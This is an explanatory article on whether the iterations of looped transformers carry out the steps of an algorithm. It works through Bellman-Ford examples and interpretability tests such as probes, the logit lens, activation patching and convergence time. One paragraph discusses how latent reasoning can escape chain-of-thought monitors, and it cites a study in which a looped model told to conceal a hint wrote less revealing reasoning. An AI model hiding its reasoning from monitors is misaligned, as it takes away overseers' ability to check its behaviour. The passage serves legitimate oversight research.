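# Do the iterations of a looped transformer correspond to the steps of an algorithm?

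## Looped transformers and what it means for an iteration to be an algorithm step

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It turns each token of its input (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to move information between positions, then uses a small feed-forward network to transform each position's vector separately. The vectors at any point in this process are together called the hidden state. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the input passes through each layer once. A looped transformer applies a single block of layers to the hidden state many times. Researchers also call such models weight-tied, recurrent-depth or depth-recurrent.

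A looped transformer applies the same block repeatedly, much as a loop in a computer program runs the same few instructions repeatedly, with each run taking the calculation a little further. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, observe that much work on these models assumes the tenth pass through the block performs the tenth step of some procedure, so more passes execute more steps. Researchers have designed training recipes and stopping rules on that assumption. Whether it holds depends on what trained models do and on which of several meanings "performs a step" is given.

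### The architecture

One update describes the whole model:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

F is the block, h(t) is the hidden state after t iterations, and e is the embedded input, which consists of the token vectors before the block acts on them. An iteration is one application of F. It updates all positions at once, since h(t) holds a vector for every position. Under strict weight sharing, F has the same weights in every iteration. After the last iteration, an output head converts the hidden state into predictions.

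The e inside the formula is optional. Some models receive the input only once, as the starting state h(0), so the state must retain whatever they still need from it. Others feed e back into the block at every iteration, which is called input injection. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, justify injection by analogy with gradient descent, which finds a minimum by repeatedly moving downhill. Each move needs the data as well as the current guess, and a procedure that received the data only at the start would not be stable. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, sort existing language models into "carry loops" without injection and "re-read loops" with it.

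Many models have ordinary layers around the block, with a prelude before it and a coda after it. Geiping and colleagues' language model, Huginn, has two prelude layers, a block of four layers and two coda layers. The prelude computes e from the tokens. The hidden state starts as random numbers, a learned matrix merges it with e at each iteration, and the coda turns the final state into a prediction of the next token. Geiping and colleagues chose this layout because the first and last layers of ordinary transformers differ noticeably from the middle ones, which are largely interchangeable. A prelude makes it harder to count steps because any work it does happens before the first iteration.

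Effective depth is the number of layers in the block multiplied by the number of iterations. Huginn applies a four-layer block, so its effective depth at 32 iterations is 128. Geiping and colleagues give 132 because they also count the four layers outside the block.

A looped transformer is naturally compared with an untied transformer of equal effective depth, for example one with 32 separate layers that each run once. The two do nearly the same amount of arithmetic, but the looped model has far fewer parameters. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained such a pair in *Inside the Loop*, with 3.22 million parameters in the looped model and 25.72 million in the untied one. An untied model with the same wiring could compute anything the looped model can by holding eight identical copies of the block, so looping adds no ability at a fixed depth. It prevents the model from learning different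 weights for each repetition of the block, in the hope that this pushes training towards a procedure that works by repetition. According to Sesodia and colleagues, a looped model might run an algorithm, advancing by a fixed number of steps per iteration, or it might only simulate a deeper untied stack with fewer parameters.

Test scores alone cannot show whether a looped model's iterations are steps of an algorithm. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), reports a 2025 comparison by Saunshi and colleagues between a 12-layer block applied twice and 24 untied layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems against 29.3 for the untied one, but it was worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). So sharing weights changes what a model learns as well as how much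 storage it takes, but these scores don't measure what either pass through the block did.

The design goes back to *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018). The Universal Transformer repeated one operation over depth, revising the vectors of all positions in parallel, whereas older recurrent networks repeated an operation along the sequence, token by token. Its block also received a signal marking the number of the current iteration, and in one variant each position could stop after a different number of iterations. In February 2025, Huginn scaled the idea to 3.5 billion parameters, with training on 800 billion tokens and a randomly drawn number of iterations that averaged about 32. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro that October. Ouro has no prelude or coda. Its two sizes, of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters,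 apply their entire stack of 24 or 48 layers four times, and Zhu and colleagues trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens. They describe such a model both as a deep transformer that saves space by sharing weights and as a system whose successive hidden states form an unwritten chain of thought. Only the chain-of-thought reading implies that an iteration accomplishes something one could name.

### Bellman-Ford on a five-node graph

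Comparing iterations with steps requires an algorithm whose steps are undisputed, such as Bellman-Ford, which finds the length of the shortest path from a source node to every other node in a directed graph whose edges have lengths. *Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Shortest Path Relaxation* (Eppstein, 2023) presents it as repeated relaxation. The algorithm keeps a tentative distance for every node, starting at zero for the source and infinity for the rest. Relaxing an edge from u to v replaces v's tentative distance with u's tentative distance plus the edge's length, if that sum is smaller. One round relaxes every edge, and in the simplest version all rounds are identical. If no cycle has negative total length, a shortest path never has to visit a node twice, so a graph of n nodes needs at most n − 1 rounds.

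There is a choice about which distances a round reads. In the pseudocode of *A Unified Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning Model Towards Interpolation and Extrapolation* (2024), round i uses only the distances that round i − 1 left behind:

dᵢ(v) = the smaller of dᵢ₋₁(v) and the least value of dᵢ₋₁(u) + w(u, v) over all edges from u to v

where w(u, v) is the length of the edge. All nodes thus update simultaneously, and one such round is one step of the algorithm.

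An example graph has a source S, four other nodes, and five edges: S to A (length 4), S to B (1), B to A (2), A to C (1) and C to D (3). The distances change as follows.

| After round | S | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | ∞ |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Round 1 reaches only the two neighbours of S. In round 2, the detour through B, of length 1 + 2, lowers A from 4 to 3. C becomes 5 in the same round because it is computed from the old value of A. Round 3 corrects C to 4, but D becomes 8 because it is computed from the old value of C. Round 4 lowers D to 7, and later rounds change nothing. After round i, every entry in the row is the length of the shortest path from S that uses at most i edges.

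This graph is useful because Bellman-Ford temporarily produces two wrong distances on it, C = 5 and D = 8. Dijkstra's algorithm, the best-known alternative, reaches the same final distances by settling nodes in order of their distance from the source, and it never produces those two values on this graph. Finding them in a model's hidden state at the right moments would be evidence that the model runs Bellman-Ford in particular, not just that it solves shortest paths.

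How much computation counts as one step is partly a matter of convention. Suppose the algorithm overwrote each distance immediately and relaxed the edges in the order listed above. C's update would then use A's new distance of 3, D's update would use C's new distance of 4, and the whole table would be finished after one round. The simultaneous version is a better match for a transformer, whose layers also update all positions at once from the previous layer's output. But a block with several layers could still perform several rounds in one iteration.

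If a looped transformer ran Bellman-Ford at one step per iteration, e would carry the list of edges, h(t) would encode row t of the table, and F would perform one round. Every round uses the edge lengths (the last change to D depends on the edge from C, which has length 3), so a model without input injection has to preserve the edge list in its hidden state throughout.

### Three claims inside one sentence

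"Iteration t carries out step t" can make three separate claims about a trained model.

The weakest claim is that the intermediate result is readable, meaning that row t of the table can be recovered from the hidden state after iteration t. A stronger claim is that the model uses this row in its next computation as the algorithm prescribes. If an experimenter changed C from 4 to 2 after the third iteration, Bellman-Ford would then compute D as 2 + 3 = 5, and a model that uses the row should also answer 5. A third claim, uniformity, is that every iteration performs the same operation. A uniform model would update a given row the same way after the first iteration as after the third.

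Shared weights do not guarantee that a block performs the same operation at every iteration. The Universal Transformer and the looped models of Sesodia and colleagues give the block the iteration number, and a block can learn to do different things for different numbers. Without that number, the hidden state can still serve as a counter. Le and colleagues describe models that add small iteration-specific corrections to the shared weights. Geiping and colleagues tried giving their block the iteration number and found that the models could not extrapolate, which is one reason Huginn does not use it.

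A model can satisfy readability and fail both of the other claims. Suppose a looped transformer runs for four iterations on the five-node graph and must report the distance to D. The only two paths from S to D are S–A–C–D, of length 8, and S–B–A–C–D, of length 7. A block with enough layers can add up both paths during the first iteration, store the smaller total in one part of the hidden state and leave it there for the output head. In another part of the state, the same block writes at iteration t the shortest distances over paths of at most t edges, computing them afresh from the edge list with a separate rule for each t. An observer who decoded this second part would see the full Bellman-Ford table in the right order: A = 4 and B = 1, then A = 3 and C = 5, then C = 4 and D = 8, then D = 7.

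Yet the answer does not depend on the table. If C is changed to 2 after the third iteration, the model still reports 7, because the 7 has been stored elsewhere since the first iteration. The iterations also do different things, since the first solves the problem and the others only fill in more rows. This model is contrived, but the gap between storing a value and using it also arises in experiments. Sesodia and colleagues make the same point about linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a quantity off the hidden state. They note that a successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model relies on it.

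Uniformity can also fail when the other conditions hold. Suppose a block performs rounds 1 and 2 in its first iteration, round 3 in its second, nothing in its third and round 4 in its fourth. Editing the intermediate distances would change the answer as it would in Bellman-Ford, so the model uses them. But nobody could infer from this what a fifth or sixth iteration would do on a longer graph. We can expect a looped model to handle bigger problems just by running longer only if its iterations are uniform and the operation they perform still works on larger inputs. Evidence that intermediate results are readable or used on small graphs does not establish uniformity.

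A model can also be uniform without matching one iteration to one step. A block that always performs two rounds per iteration would leave A = 3 and C = 5 after its first iteration and the finished table after its second. It would still be running Bellman-Ford, so a test that required row t after iteration t would wrongly count it as a failure.

### Four views of what the iterations do

Researchers hold four broad views of what the iterations of a trained looped transformer do. The first is that each iteration performs one step of a known algorithm, so finding the distance to D takes four iterations. The second is that training determines how much work each iteration does, so a model trained on this graph with only two iterations would do two rounds in each. The third is that the model learns a parallel algorithm, which joins partial results so that each iteration can double the length of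 path covered, and two doublings are enough for the four edges to D. The fourth is that the iterations refine a rough answer towards a stable one, and no iteration has to produce a particular partial result.

The final result may not distinguish the views, because different procedures can reach the same one. Bellman-Ford ends at a row of distances that further rounds leave unchanged, as a process of refinement would. The views differ on how the row changes before that point and on how the number of iterations needed grows with the size of the problem.

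The answer also matters for overseeing AI systems. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that text for signs of misbehaviour, but reasoning inside the block leaves no text to read. This worry spread in September 2026 after reports that a new architecture might make the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The evidence so far is mixed. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, found that raising one Ouro model from four iterations to eight made its written reasoning less revealing on some tasks when they told it to conceal a hint. However, looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than comparable untied ones. If iterations corresponded to algorithm steps, an observer could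 check the intermediate values as well as the text. On the five-node graph, for example, C should be 5 after the second iteration, and any other value would be a warning, provided the model computes its answer from that number.

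## How to test whether an iteration carries out a step

We need different experiments to show that an intermediate result is readable, that the model uses it, and that every iteration performs the same operation. An invented example makes these experiments easy to compare because we can decide beforehand what the model does.

Suppose ten nodes form the cycle K → R → M → W → J → N → G → T → P → D → K. The prompt lists the edges, and the task is to find the node four hops from K, which is J. Two looped transformers, each given six iterations, both answer correctly. The hop-by-hop model stores the current node and the number of hops left, moves one hop per iteration, and stops changing when no hops are left. The early-answer model resembles the contrived model on the five-node graph. It stores J in its first iteration, and at each iteration it also records the node that the hop-by-hop model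 would store, but it never uses this record.

| After iteration | Hop-by-hop: current node | Hop-by-hop: hops left | Early-answer: stored answer | Early-answer: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K | 4 | none | K |
| 1 | R | 3 | J | R |
| 2 | M | 2 | J | M |
| 3 | W | 1 | J | W |
| 4 | J | 0 | J | J |
| 5 | J | 0 | J | J |
| 6 | J | 0 | J | J |

### Linear probes

An experimenter can look for the second node of the walk with a linear probe. They run the model on many prompts, save the hidden state after iteration 2, train a linear classifier to predict the node from some of those states, and measure its accuracy on the rest. Sesodia and colleagues did this after every layer and for every hop on 16-node cycles. They used 5,000 prompts with five questions each and set 1,000 prompts aside for measurement, so a probe could not score well by recognising a graph from its training data.

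A probe may score well because of what it has learned itself, not because of what the state contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed subtracting the accuracy of a control probe:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by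 memorising words.

Sesodia and colleagues used a simpler control, in which they shuffled the labels. Shuffled labels have no regular connection to the prompts, so memorising them doesn't help a probe on new prompts. Their control probes never scored above 0.19, compared with 1/16 (about 0.06) for guessing. Selectivity in their experiments is therefore close to accuracy minus chance. They count a hop as decodable if its selectivity reaches 0.5.

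The choice of control determines what selectivity rules out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, to measure what the probe read beyond position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe could tell successes from failures at a given position. Selectivity against the second control was positive for all 50 probes but modest, averaging below 0.3 on each of the two language models tested.

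In the invented example, a probe for M after iteration 2 succeeds on both models. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, describes a common belief that linear probes find features the model uses, while more complex probes may find features it doesn't use. The early-answer model's log is a counterexample, because a linear probe can decode it but the model doesn't use it. Probes can also miss a step, for example if the model stores the node in a form that no linear classifier can decode. One of Sesodia and colleagues' models answered 99% of eight-hop questions although their probes could not decode hops 2 to 7.

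### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no trained classifier. The experimenter stops the run after iteration t and applies the model's own output head to the hidden state, which gives the answer the model would have produced if limited to t iterations. After iteration 2, the lens would show M for the hop-by-hop model and J for the early-answer model, so it can distinguish the two models, which the probe could not.

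But this works only if the head can read the intermediate state. If the hop-by-hop model stored its node in a form that the head could read only when no hops were left, the lens would show nothing useful until iteration 4. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, makes the same point about ordinary transformers, and adds that a decoded token shows at most what can be recovered from the state, not what the model uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that on the language model GPT-Neo the lens systematically favoured some tokens until the very end of the network, and that it worked poorly on several other models. That paper introduced the tuned lens, which learns to translate intermediate states. A learned translation may be more accurate, but like a probe it can add information of its own.

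Training a looped transformer with varying numbers of iterations should reduce this problem, because the head then learns to read states from many iterations. Sesodia and colleagues trained each model with a single, fixed number of iterations. For each number, the lens's outputs followed the walk in only one of the training runs they examined.

### Activation patching

Probes and the lens only read the hidden state. Activation patching changes it by copying a state from one run into another and letting the second run finish. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Copying a state from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is enough to restore the right answer. Copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the original state was necessary. These tests can give different results. Corrupting one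 component leaves the answer intact if another can produce it alone, and restoring one component doesn't recover the answer if the model also needs another that is still corrupted.

Patching a looped transformer requires choosing both a position in the text and an iteration. Suppose the donor prompt has the same ten-node graph but starts from N, so its answer is D. After iteration 2, the experimenter copies the donor's state into the original run at the position where the model will write its answer. The hop-by-hop model now holds T with two hops left, and it continues through P to D. The early-answer model also answers D, because the copied state already contains the donor's answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model relies on the copied state, but not that it was still following the graph hop by hop.

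A donor with a different graph is more informative. Suppose the donor also starts from K but has edges K → P → G → R → N, so after two hops it is at G. If the experimenter copies only the state at the answer position, the hop-by-hop model continues from G along the original edges, through T to P. The early-answer model outputs N, the donor's answer. Only a model that combines the copied node with the edges in its own prompt would produce P. Sesodia and colleagues ran both versions of the test on their trained models, and the different-graph version succeeded far less often.

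A patch must also cover everything that carries the relevant information. In Sesodia and colleagues' task, nodes 10 to 15 each take two tokens, one for each digit. When they patched only the position that predicts the first digit, the second digit changed to the donor's in fewer than a tenth of cases, so they also patched the position that holds the first digit. Some models also have backup components that take over when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

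Patching can show that a model only appears to follow a long chain of steps. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on chains of up to 40 relations between entities, and the models still did well on chains of 80. They then took an example with 60 relations and replaced its hidden state, one position and iteration at a time, with the state from an unrelated example. The patches that changed the answer most were concentrated on the last few relations. The final entity could often be predicted from those relations alone, so the model could often answer correctly without following the rest of the chain. Kohli and colleagues rebuilt their dataset to remove this shortcut.

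Most patching experiments change one place at a time, so they can miss how two places work together. The hop-by-hop model uses both the current node and the number of hops left. After iteration 2, changing the node from M to T gives D, and changing the number of hops left from two to one gives W. If the model performs the same operation whatever the values, changing both should give P, but neither single change tests this. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much single patches can miss for possible mechanisms described by polynomials of degree up to three, with linear connections between the places patched. Single patches cannot detect differences along 30.0% of the dimensions of this class when there are two places, and 71.4% when there are five. Leaving out joint changes does not always matter in practice. In a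 well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, the effect of one attention head changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size when they also changed a head feeding into it.

### Skipping iterations

One test is to skip an iteration and check whether the answer changes. To skip iteration 3, an experimenter passes the state after iteration 2 straight to iteration 4. Unless the block receives the iteration number, this test measures how many iterations a run can lose without changing its answer, but not which iterations carried out the necessary steps. Every iteration applies the same block to the same input, so removing any one of six is the same as running five. Both invented models still answer J after any single removal. The hop-by-hop model needs four iterations, so removing any three would leave it at W.

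Researchers also test whether successive iterations resemble each other. They compare hidden states, attention patterns or Jacobians, which are matrices describing how a small change to the state before an iteration alters the state after it. Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues explains why these tests, too, say little when applied late in a run. Write G(h) = F(h, e) for one iteration on a fixed input, and T for the iteration budget. Suppose that after iteration τ* the state reaches a fixed point h*, so that G(h*) = h*, and that at least k iterations remain. Then:

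- skipping any k iterations after τ* leaves the output unchanged;
- the Jacobian is the same at every iteration from τ* onwards;
- any features computed from the states, and any map of influences between those features, are also the same from τ* onwards.

None of these facts restricts what the model did before τ*.

The proof is that applying G to h* any number of times gives h* again, so the run ends at h* with or without the skipped iterations. The Jacobians and features also stop changing, because they depend only on the state. The proof doesn't use any iteration before the state reached h*, so it doesn't establish what those iterations did.

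Trained models may only approach a fixed point, and Zhang and colleagues give an approximate version of their proposition for this case. If each late iteration moves the state by at most a small distance ε, and the block brings nearby states closer together, then skipping late iterations changes the final state by at most order ε. The Jacobians also differ by at most order ε. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues had earlier proved a related result, that attention patterns change little between iterations once the state changes little. They also found that the language model Ouro keeps drifting and reaches no fixed point, so the proposition does not cover every looped model.

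To see whether such tests fail in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers. Each model learned either to add one to a binary number or to compute prefix parity, which means determining at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. The training recipes differed in whether they used input injection, whether they gave the model learned position information, and whether the number of iterations was fixed or grew with the input. They ran each recipe from four random starting points, or seeds. All 64 models scored perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but on longer inputs their scores ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. Even within a single recipe, scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.95 depending on the seed.

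The usual tests did not distinguish the good models from the bad. In all 50 models that solved enough examples to measure, skipping one iteration never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The Jacobians of neighbouring iterations were similar in every model, with alignment scores between 0.85 and 0.99. No similarity measure had a rank correlation with length generalization above 0.32 in absolute value. In the final third of the run, each iteration changed the state by less than 1% on solved inputs, as one would expect from the proposition. Zhang and colleagues note that this does not prove that the block draws states together. These results leave open whether the models ran an algorithm in their early iterations.

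Zhang and colleagues also tried removing one, two or four consecutive iterations from every starting point. They report that models which solve their inputs a few positions at a time kept all their answers only when the gap began after the model had finished solving the input. This is puzzling for a block that does not receive the iteration number, because where the gap starts should make no difference.

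### Convergence time

Zhang and colleagues measure when the answer at each position settles. For an input of length n that the model solves, they apply the output head after every iteration and record the answer at each position i. The convergence time τ(n, i) is the smallest k for which the answer at position i stays the same from iteration k through the final iteration, T. The largest convergence time over all positions, τ_max(n), is the number of iterations the whole input takes to settle.

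They look at how τ_max grows with n:

- If it stays flat, the model uses a shortcut that takes the same time at any length, or it only refines an answer.
- If it grows like log n, the model uses a parallel algorithm that joins partial results.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the model works through the input serially.

In the invented walk, the number of hops corresponds to n. When it increases from four to eight, the hop-by-hop model's convergence time rises from 4 to 8, while the early-answer model's stays at 1 if its first iteration can handle eight hops. The convergence time of a model that doubled the path length it covered at each iteration would rise from 2 to 3. Convergence time therefore distinguishes all three models, and measuring it requires no probe or donor run.

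To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues forced a model to work serially by training it on prefix parity and revealing only one token per iteration. The answer at position 20, for example, could not settle before iteration 20 except by luck. The slope of τ_max against n was 1.00, as expected. The control for shortcuts, a set of parity models trained with a fixed number of iterations, gave a less clear result, with slopes of 0.39 to 0.41 over the narrow range of lengths those models could solve. The calibration also did not include a model known to take logarithmic time. A linear result from this measure is therefore better supported than a flat or logarithmic one.

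Even with calibration, convergence time shows only when the output settled, which may not be when the computation finished. If the early-answer model found J in its first iteration but kept it in a form the head could not read until iteration 4, τ would be 4. If that delay grew with the number of hops, the model would look serial. When there are few possible answers, τ at a single position may instead be too early. For example, an unfinished parity calculation has an even chance of already showing the right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore make claims about mechanism only where patching confirms that damage from a changed state spreads as expected from the convergence times.

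### Which measurements predict generalization

If measurements from early in the run capture the algorithm, they should also predict which models will cope with longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three groups of 16 models, with only the random seed differing inside each group. One group learned parity. The other two learned to compute running products of permutations, drawn either from S₄, the 24 ways to reorder four objects, or from A₅, a set of 60 reorderings of five objects. All measurements came from inputs of at most 32 tokens, and the outcome was accuracy on longer inputs. (The main text gives the test lengths as 64 and 128, an appendix as 32 and 64.)

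Two of the measurements concern the computation frontier, the boundary between positions the model has solved and those it hasn't. Frontier speed is the number of positions solved per iteration. Frontier completion is how far the frontier gets on a 32-token input within the training budget. The other three are the similarity of neighbouring hidden states, the alignment of neighbouring Jacobians, and path independence, a score for whether runs from different starting states reach the same final state. The table gives each measurement's rank correlation with accuracy on longer inputs.

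| Measurement | S₄ | A₅ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier speed | +0.87 | undefined | +0.38 |
| Frontier completion | +0.83 | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| Hidden-state similarity | −0.02 | −0.77 | +0.01 |
| Jacobian alignment | −0.61 | −0.79 | +0.11 |
| Path independence | +0.31 | −0.66 | +0.21 |

A frontier measurement was the best predictor in all three groups, but the similarity tests were still useful on A₅. Some A₅ seeds learned the task and others failed outright. The failures settled early into an unchanging state, which a similarity test can detect. The success of frontier completion is also not very surprising, because a model that cannot finish 32 tokens within its budget is unlikely to do well on longer inputs, whatever algorithm it uses. Frontier speed on S₄ is better evidence that how a model works matters, although the correlation comes from only 16 models.

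### Tracing training examples to iterations

All the tests so far examine a finished model, whereas step-decomposed influence estimates which iterations a training example affected. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) builds it from an existing estimate, TracIn. For a training example z and a test example z′, TracIn takes the gradient of the model's loss on each, which is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, a training update that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′. TracIn takes their dot product, weights it by the learning rate, and adds up the results over several saved versions of the model.

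In a looped transformer, every iteration uses the same weights w, so the gradient for those weights is a sum with one term per iteration:

dℓ/dw = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_T

Here ℓ is the loss, and φ_t is the part of the gradient that comes from using the weights at iteration t. Kaissis and colleagues split the gradient of the test example in this way and take the dot product of each part with the full gradient of the training example. This gives one influence score per iteration, and the scores add up exactly to the TracIn score for the shared block. The separate scores can reveal effects that cancel in the total. For example, a training example that scores +3 at the second iteration and −3 at the fifth has a total of zero, even though it affected both iterations.

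Kaissis and colleagues tried the method on a looped transformer that computes the parity of a string of bits. On the input 0101…, the influence scores rose and fell with a period of four iterations, which suggested that the computation repeats in a four-iteration cycle. They then looked for evidence in the hidden state and found that it also nearly repeated every four iterations. This is expected if the model takes in one bit per iteration, since the running parity of 0101… goes 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeats. They sorted the hidden states into four clusters and used a lookup table to turn the final cluster into an answer. The table gave the correct answer on every new alternating input and on about 93% of general 40-bit inputs.

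The scores measure how well gradients align, and Kaissis and colleagues caution that the scores do not prove that removing a training example would change the model's behaviour. A high score at an iteration also does not show that the iteration performed a step. In a 328-million-parameter looped language model, the last iteration usually accounted for at least half of the total influence, regardless of how many iterations were run. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its iterations. A simpler possibility is that each iteration brings nearby states closer together. Gradients would then shrink as they pass back through each iteration, so late iterations would receive most of the influence even if the most important computation happened early.

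## The case for one step per iteration: hand-built constructions and learned Bellman-Ford

Several constructions with hand-chosen weights prove that a looped transformer can execute an algorithm in order, one piece per iteration. These proofs don't show whether training would find such weights, and for Bellman-Ford the best evidence on that question comes from graph neural networks, not transformers.

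### A looped transformer that runs a stored program

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose weights that turn a looped transformer into a simple computer. They divided the positions of the hidden state into a scratchpad, a memory and a list of instructions. Every position carries its index in binary as an address. The scratchpad also holds a program counter, the address of the next instruction.

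The computer has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c, and otherwise it continues with the next one. With enough memory, programs made only of this instruction can compute anything a computer can.

For example, on the five-node graph used earlier, A first gets the distance 4, and the detour through B has length 3. With 3 at address a and a copy of the 4 at address b, SUBLEQ subtracts 3 from 4 and gets 1. Because the result is positive, the program continues to the instructions that replace the old distance. A detour of length 5 would have given −1, and the program would have jumped past those instructions.

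Ten layers execute one instruction:

1. One layer copies the current instruction into the scratchpad. Attention compares the program counter with every address and scores the matching one highest.
2. One layer fetches the numbers at a and b, using two attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer).
3. Three layers do the subtraction in binary.
4. One layer writes the result to b.
5. Three layers check the sign of the result and set the program counter to c or to the next address.
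6. One layer rounds every entry to −1, 0 or 1. Attention always gives a little weight to wrong addresses, and rounding stops these errors from building up.

A program ends with an instruction that leaves the memory unchanged and jumps to itself, so further iterations change nothing.

This model's intermediate results are readable, and it uses them. Every iteration also does the same kind of work, fetching and executing one instruction. But an instruction is much smaller than a step of Bellman-Ford. Relaxing one edge takes several instructions, and a round on the five-node graph relaxes five edges, so one round would take many iterations.

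Giannou and colleagues also describe a more flexible machine, whose instructions can call any function from a fixed set, such as matrix multiplication. Its block needs nine layers plus those of the deepest function, and each iteration runs one instruction. If one of the functions performed a full round of Bellman-Ford, each iteration that called it would complete one step of the algorithm. The designer therefore decides how much of the algorithm each iteration performs.

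### Attention heads that read the graph

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, keep the graph outside the hidden state. Some of their attention heads compute

A · P · X · W

where A is the adjacency matrix (a table of edge lengths), P is the attention pattern, X is the hidden state with one row per node and an extra row for shared variables, and W is a weight matrix. When the attention pattern picks out one node, the product delivers the lengths of that node's edges to the rows of its neighbours. The heads read the same matrix at every iteration, which is a form of input injection. The number of weights doesn't grow with the graph.

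Feed-forward layers make the comparisons. To test whether c is less than d, the model computes

[ReLU(d − c) − ReLU(d − c − ε)] / ε

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.1, comparing 3 with 4 gives (1 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 1, meaning true. Comparing 3.95 with 4 gives 0.5, which is neither true nor false.

With these parts, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis build a block of 17 layers and three attention heads that runs Dijkstra's algorithm. Another block of the same size runs breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of hops from the source. This block gives each newly found node a higher priority number than the one found before it, and always visits the node with the lowest number next.

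Neither construction completes a step in every iteration. A step of Dijkstra's algorithm settles the nearest unsettled node, which requires taking a minimum over all nodes. While the minimum routine runs, flags in the hidden state prevent the rest of the algorithm from changing anything. The routine takes on the order of n iterations for a graph with n nodes, so settling one node does too.

A wider model can be faster. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) gives a hand-built two-layer transformer, without a loop, that runs Dijkstra's algorithm by feeding its output back as input. It settles one node per pass and finishes in exactly n − 1 passes, but its vectors have 5n + 1 entries, so the model's width grows with the graph.

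Finite precision limits the graphs that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's models can handle, in three ways:

- The models label nodes with points on a circle. If the smallest angle that the computer can represent is δ, there are at most 2π/δ labels.
- The comparison needs differences of at least ε to give a clean answer.
- To choose between two values, the model subtracts a large constant Ω from the unwanted one and applies ReLU. If Ω is 100 and the unwanted value is 130, the remaining 30 contaminates the result.

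For Dijkstra's algorithm, the number of nodes can be at most proportional to 1/δ, and the longest shortest-path distance at most proportional to Ωε. For breadth-first search, the number of nodes is also limited to order Ω, because the algorithm's priority numbers rise as it finds more nodes. Outside these limits, the model may give wrong answers or never halt.

### One iteration per written token

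A language model using chain of thought writes intermediate tokens and reads each one back before it writes the next. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that a looped transformer can do this internally. Suppose an untied transformer with L layers reads n tokens and then writes m more. Given the same n tokens followed by m blank placeholders, a looped transformer whose block has L layers plus a constant number of extra ones can produce the same final output in m iterations.

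The proof has each iteration fill one placeholder:

- The L original layers compute, at the last filled position, the scores from which the untied model would choose its next token.
- Feed-forward layers pick the token with the highest score and turn it back into an input vector, as if the model had written the token and read it.
- An attention head copies this vector one position to the right, into the next placeholder.
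- A counter shows which positions are already filled. The block restores their input vectors, which the L layers have overwritten, so that the next iteration starts from clean inputs.

After iteration t, the first t placeholders hold the first t tokens of the chain of thought, so each iteration corresponds exactly to one token, but not necessarily to one step of the algorithm. If the chain of thought wrote out the distance table for the five-node graph one number at a time, each round of Bellman-Ford would take five iterations.

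The theorem also fixes n and m before choosing the looped model, and the number of extra vector entries needed to hold the counter grows with log(n + m). It therefore doesn't provide one model that handles longer problems by running for more iterations. It also doesn't show that one token per iteration is the best a looped transformer can do. Saunshi and colleagues point out that an iteration can work on several positions at once, and they give other constructions that need only logarithmically many iterations.

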